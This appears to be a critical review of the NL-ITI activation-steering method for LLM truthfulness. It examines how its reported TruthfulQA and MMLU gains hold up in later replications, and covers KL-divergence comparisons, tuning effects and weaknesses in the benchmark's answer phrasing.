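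The same catalogue allows a check on two other subjects in the March results:

| Subject | Validation questions | Value of one question (percentage points) | Value of two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business ethics | 11 | 9.1 | 18.2 |
| High school government and politics | 21 | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| Elementary mathematics | 41 | 2.4 | 4.9 |

A gain of nearly ten points in politics, or nearly five in mathematics, could likewise rest on two questions.

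A two-question gain can easily happen by chance. If an intervention with no real benefit had a 10% chance of correcting the answer to any given question and a 10% chance of spoiling it, it would show a net gain of two or more questions about 15% of the time in a subject with 11 questions. TensorFlow lists at least six subjects of that size, so at least one of them would more likely than not show such a gain. MMLU has 57 subjects, so an author who picks out the largest gains will nearly always find some to report.

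The June abstract of *Non-Linear Inference Time Intervention Improving LLM Truthfulness* (2024) no longer mentions business ethics. The first author's web page for the paper still has the March abstract, including the 18% gain.

### Is NL-ITI less invasive?

That page also still includes the claim that NL-ITI performs better than ITI "while being less invasive in the behavior of LLM", as measured by KL divergence. This claim is also missing from the June abstract.

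The claim is ambiguous because each method's KL rises with α and K, so an experimenter can lower it by reducing either one. The KL values reported with the headline scores are for settings the authors chose for accuracy. A non-linear probe also doesn't keep KL low by itself, since in the ablation it had a KL of 1.40 without averaging.

A fairer comparison is between the methods' scores at the same KL, and the June version includes a plot of this kind. A higher score at equal KL supports the claim that NL-ITI gains more accuracy for a given amount of disturbance to the model. That would be an advantage, but it is different from disturbing the model less, and the word "invasive" doesn't distinguish the two. Tuning also affects this comparison, because a lucky choice of τ and ρ raises a method's MC1 without raising its KL.

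CE and KL matter alongside MC1 because two interventions can have almost the same multiple-choice accuracy even when one leaves the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. In 2023, Li and colleagues tried a version of ITI that picked individual numbers from the activations of all the heads, instead of picking whole heads. Its multiple-choice accuracy was 28.7%, almost the same as the 28.8% of ordinary ITI. But its CE was 4.01 against 2.41 (a perplexity of 55 against 11), and its KL was 1.95 against 0.27.

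## What other groups found when they tested it

Two research groups have since used NL-ITI as a baseline in papers introducing their own methods. NL-ITI's largest lead over ITI in either paper was 5.2 points, far below the 13.84 points on MC1 originally reported. On some models, NL-ITI scored below ITI or below the model with no intervention.

### Six chat models

In *TruthFlow*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained on 408 TruthfulQA questions and tested on the other 409. They asked the model for a concise answer and included no worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4 judged the written answers.

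| Chat model | MC1, plain | MC1, ITI | MC1, NL-ITI | True*Info, plain | True*Info, ITI | True*Info, NL-ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32.03 | 30.81 | 31.30 | 44.56 | 43.11 | 38.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 28.12 | 27.14 | 28.61 | 52.79 | 47.43 | 52.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.76 | 35.45 | 36.19 | 47.97 | 49.32 | 49.46 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 47.43 | 46.70 | 44.74 | 74.39 | 71.07 | 70.95 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 47.43 | 43.52 | 43.77 | 69.99 | 64.34 | 65.03 |
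| Gemma-2-9B | 35.21 | 36.43 | 34.47 | 58.33 | 61.46 | 48.95 |

On MC1, NL-ITI scored higher than ITI on four of the six models and higher than the unmodified model on two. It answered 1, 2, 3 and 6 more questions correctly than ITI on those four models and 8 fewer on each of the other two, with each question worth 0.24 points. Across all six models, ITI got four more answers right out of 2,454, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

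Wang and colleagues' result counts against a lead as large as the original. On LLaMA-2-7B, a lead of 13.84 points would be 57 questions, but they found a lead of two questions. The standard error of that difference is at most 3.9 points, even if the two methods never got the same question right, so the small test set doesn't explain the shortfall.

MC1 is also unstable. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) repeats an earlier warning that MC1 is "winner-takes-all" and that MC2 is more stable. On MC2, NL-ITI scored higher than ITI on only two of the six models.

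Hoscilowicz and colleagues had tested NL-ITI only on multiple choice, so the written answers are a new test. On LLaMA-2-7B, NL-ITI cut the share of answers judged truthful from 49.39% to 42.79%, while the share judged informative hardly changed. On Gemma-2-9B, both shares fell, and their product was 12.5 points lower with NL-ITI than with ITI. NL-ITI's largest gain over an unmodified model was 1.5 points, on Llama-3-8B.

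### Three models, with and without few-shot prompting

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reported more favorable results for NL-ITI in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*. They used two-fold cross-validation, with 326 questions for training, 82 for choosing settings and 407 for testing. Two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 judged the written answers. They also tested each intervention with a prompt containing 50 worked examples ("few-shot" in the table).

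| Model | MC1, no intervention | MC1, ITI | MC1, NL-ITI | True*Info, no intervention | True*Info, ITI | True*Info, NL-ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.58 | 27.78 | 32.97 | 21.15 | 26.52 | 29.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 30.36 | 32.07 | 33.02 | 32.88 | 35.92 | 35.98 |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 35.38 | 37.46 | 39.01 | 51.87 | 57.02 | 57.13 |
| LLaMA-7B, few-shot | 34.03 | 35.50 | 38.37 | 36.13 | 40.63 | 45.97 |
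| Llama-3-8B, few-shot | 35.74 | 35.50 | 34.15 | 36.32 | 40.63 | 40.70 |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat, few-shot | 40.76 | 41.50 | 42.15 | 55.97 | 56.78 | 59.62 |

Without worked examples, NL-ITI led ITI on MC1 by 5.2, 0.95 and 1.55 points. With them it led by 2.9 points on LLaMA-7B and 0.65 on LLaMA-2-13B. On Llama-3-8B it scored 1.6 points below the prompt alone. (ITI's few-shot row for Llama-3-8B may contain a copying slip, because three of its four published figures are identical to those for LLaMA-7B. The comparison with the prompt alone doesn't depend on that row.)

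The prompt alone also scored higher on MC1 than NL-ITI alone on all three models. A user who has 50 worked examples and can accommodate the longer prompt might therefore do better to start with the prompt and treat NL-ITI as an optional addition.

LLaMA-7B's written answers were less informative with NL-ITI than with ITI, which MC1 doesn't measure. NL-ITI raised the share of answers judged truthful to 38.04%, ten points above ITI, but the product of the truthful and informative shares rose by only 2.5 points. The informative share must therefore have dropped from about 95% with ITI to about 76% with NL-ITI, so many of the extra truthful answers were probably evasions.

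Nguyen and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which was the same for ITI and NL-ITI to two decimal places on each of the three models (0.07, 0.13 and 0.17). By this measure, NL-ITI disturbed the models as much as ITI did, though it achieved higher multiple-choice accuracy.

### Why the results differ

Despite their apparent disagreement, the two papers found similar leads for NL-ITI over ITI on MC1. On the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B, the lead was 1.47 points in one paper and 1.55 in the other. On Llama-3-8B, the leads were 0.74 and 0.95 points, although Nguyen and colleagues may have used the version without chat training. These leads are small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent across the two papers.

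The main disagreement is over whether either intervention improves on the unmodified model. On LLaMA-2-13B, ITI raised the score by 2.1 points in one paper and lowered it by 1.0 in the other. The unmodified model's MC1 score also differs by 7.3 points between the papers, so the prompts or the scoring must differ.

Training data may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues kept only the best true answer and the first false answer to each question, which left 816 question–answer pairs, compared with about 2,400 for Nguyen and colleagues and over 2,900 in the original experiment. If the baselines used the same reduced set, their rankings of heads would be noisier, and this would harm an MLP probe more than a linear one.

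Another possible reason is the choice of settings. The *TruthFlow* appendix lists the layer, strength and training time used for TruthFlow on each model, but no settings for NL-ITI. Values of K and α that work for LLaMA-7B may not work for Gemma or Mistral, and an intervention that is too strong can easily make a model perform worse than it would with none.

Both groups were promoting rival methods, so they had more reason to tune their own than to tune NL-ITI. But Nguyen and colleagues reported a higher MC1 score for NL-ITI than for their own method on LLaMA-7B (32.97 to 30.91), so they probably didn't weaken the baseline deliberately.

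Neither few-shot prompting nor the amount of training data fully explains the original 13.84-point lead. Nguyen and colleagues used few-shot prompting and had nearly as many training pairs as the original study, but NL-ITI led by at most 2.9 points in their tests.

The choice of model and the tuning could still explain the gap. Nguyen and colleagues did not test LLaMA-2-7B. They also chose settings on separate questions, whereas Hoscilowicz and colleagues tuned on the evaluation questions. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A proper replication would use LLaMA-2-7B chat, the original few-shot prompt and separate tuning questions, and neither group combined all three.

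### ITI as a yardstick

Even a solid lead over ITI matters less if ITI itself achieves little. In 2023, ITI raised True*Info on LLaMA-7B by 11.8 points, but three papers from 2026 found smaller gains, or losses, on newer models.

Choi, Choi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate answers from LLaMA-2-7B chat on a scale from 0 to 1 (*The Truth Stays in the Family*, 2026). Skifstad, Yang and Chou used fine-tuned judges to evaluate four models (*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, 2026). *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counted how many answers to 100 questions were both truthful and informative.

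| Test | Model | Measure | Plain (%) | ITI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B chat | Truthfulness | 56.40 | 57.64 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | True*Info | 48.64 | 47.54 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | True*Info | 46.22 | 53.24 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-14B | True*Info | 53.17 | 57.01 |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-32B | True*Info | 55.29 | 53.24 |
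| *A Controlled Study* | Llama-3-8B chat | Truthful and informative | 59.0 | 56.0 |

The difference in the last row amounts to three questions, which is no evidence of harm. The paper prints the change as −2.0, which doesn't match its scores. But sampling answers with a little randomness, at a temperature of 0.3, scored 61.0 alone in the same test. If ITI improves the score there, the gain is too small to detect with 100 questions.

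By 2026, ITI was an easy baseline to beat. Skifstad and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, so poor tuning is less likely to explain ITI's weak results in their tests. ITI did best on Llama-3-8B, where it raised truthfulness by 11.6 points but lowered informativeness by 7.3. On Qwen-2.5-32B, ITI lost two points, while their own method reached 84.70%. That method measures the activation at each layer as the model runs and adjusts the steering accordingly, which a constant vector can't do. A simpler controller of the same kind reached 78.52%.

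*REAL* (2025) gives some support to the idea behind NL-ITI, that ITI picks its heads badly. It kept ITI's mass mean shift and number of heads (48) but ranked the heads by a different method. On Qwen2.5-7B, True*Info rose from 14.82% to 32.11%. On LLaMA-2-7B chat, truthfulness rose from 54.59% to 77.64%, and informativeness from 6.23% to 27.55%. The judge in *REAL* was evidently much stricter about informativeness than GPT-4 was in *TruthFlow*, where about 90% of the same model's answers passed, so only the differences mean much. They suggest that a better ranking can improve results a lot, but not that an MLP probe provides one.

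### Changing the answer format

NL-ITI's vectors and its main test both come from TruthfulQA, so the vectors might move the model towards truth or only towards something about how the benchmark presents true answers.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, found a way to test, in a related setting, whether a steering vector carries an answer's meaning or its option letter. They used NormBank, a collection of social situations in which a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected. They assigned these labels to options A, B and C, computed a steering vector, then froze it and reassigned the letters. If "expected" moves from C to A, a vector that carries the meaning "expected" should now favour A, while one that carries the letter should still favour C.

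Gao and colleagues tested a method modelled on ITI under five reassignments of the letters. Averaged over three models, the vector had a larger effect on the original letters than on the meaning in all five, and it still pushed towards the intended meaning in only two. They had excluded a fourth model because the method produced no gain on it even with the letters unchanged.

The pattern didn't hold in every test. With a different method, which adds a difference of means to a whole layer, the effect followed the letters on NormBank, but on a dataset of everyday moral judgements it followed the meaning under all five reassignments.

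MC1 has no option letters, so this shortcut can't explain NL-ITI's gain. But a difference of means captures anything that differs on average between the two training sets. In NormBank that included the option letter, and in TruthfulQA it could include a style of answering. NL-ITI could be tested similarly by freezing the vectors, rewording the held-out answers so that true and false ones share a style, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

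Gao and colleagues also compared multiple-choice scores with written answers, using published vectors for LLaMA-2 chat models. A vector for refusal greatly raised the multiple-choice score but did not increase refusals when the model wrote freely. A vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic. *TruthFlow* reported a similar mismatch for NL-ITI, which scored slightly higher than ITI on LLaMA-2-7B's MC1 but much lower on its written answers.

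### Weaknesses in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has a recognisable style. Its questions invite a myth as the answer, so the true answer is often a denial. Wang and colleagues' sample answers from their steered model include "Nothing usually happens if you rub an old lamp", and others that begin by saying there is no consensus or that no universal rules exist.

In January 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice questions without seeing the questions themselves, using only clues in the wording of the options. For example, the false options are often variations on a single myth, which makes the true answer the odd one out.

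The original MC1 procedure presents each answer to the model separately, so the model can't use the odd-one-out clue, but it can still use clues within a single answer. Suppose a model assigns "You get seven years of bad luck" a probability of 0.030 and "Nothing in particular happens" 0.020. An intervention that makes every denial 1.6 times as probable raises the second answer to 0.032, and the model scores a point without any change in what it represents about mirrors.

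NL-ITI is more exposed to this problem than an ordinary model, because any consistent difference in phrasing between the benchmark's true and false answers becomes part of the shift vectors. It is unknown how much of the 16.65-point gain over the plain model comes from phrasing, but the decision tree's score shows that phrasing could account for much of it.

Also in January 2025, the TruthfulQA team released a version with only two options per question, the best true answer and the best false one, and recommended it over MC1 and MC2. With two options, a model can't find the answer by picking the odd one out. A preference for denials would still help on questions where only the true answer is a denial.

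The revision also raises the score expected from guessing, from about one in five on MC1 to one in two. NL-ITI's MC1 score of 50.19% would be about what guessing gets on the new version. If the answers keep their wording and the tester still scores them one at a time, a model that ranks the true answer above every false one must also rank it above the best false one. NL-ITI's binary score would then be at least 50.19%, and the plain model's at least 33.54%. The gap between them could shrink or grow.

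TruthfulQA's creators found that most models perform similarly on the old and new versions of the benchmark, and concluded that earlier results remain valid. That is reassuring for ordinary models, but it provides little evidence about a model steered with vectors made from the benchmark's own answers.

### Whether transfer settles the matter

Other benchmarks can avoid the problem, because a preference for denials shouldn't help with school science or a law exam. But NL-ITI gained only 1.83 points on MMLU, with settings apparently tuned for that benchmark. Even if all of that gain is real, it leaves most of the TruthfulQA gain unexplained.

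Both outside groups included ITI in their transfer tests, but not NL-ITI. Wang and colleagues applied ITI to Llama-3-8B and judged its written answers to general-knowledge questions. The share judged truthful fell from 36.74% to 25.76% on HaluEval, from 57.78% to 49.22% on Natural Questions and from 64.02% to 58.56% on TriviaQA. The answers also became less informative. One would expect these drops if the model had learned to treat every question as a trick question, but too large an α could also cause them.

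The same researchers' own method, TruthFlow, raised truthfulness by 12.5 points on TruthfulQA with the same model, but by less than one point on each of the other three datasets, even after they adjusted its settings for each. So ITI isn't the only method that helps much more on TruthfulQA than on these other datasets.

Nguyen and colleagues found milder effects when they tested ITI on LLaMA-7B. True*Info fell from 17.16% to 16.97% on Natural Questions and rose from 87.82% to 91.14% on TriviaQA, while MC1 changed by at most half a percentage point on both.

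*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes directions that mark truth across many kinds of statement from directions that work for only one kind. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, most of the specialised directions improved truthfulness when used for steering, while the general direction made it worse. A vector that works well on popular misconceptions may be one of the specialised kind, which would limit how well it transfers to other kinds of statement.

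In the same experiments, intervening had very little effect when the model initially favoured the false answer, and much more when it already favoured the true one. MC1 rises only when the model switches from a false answer to the true one, and NL-ITI's score implies a net gain of about 136 correct answers. If NL-ITI's vectors behaved like the truth directions in that study, a gain this large would be surprising.
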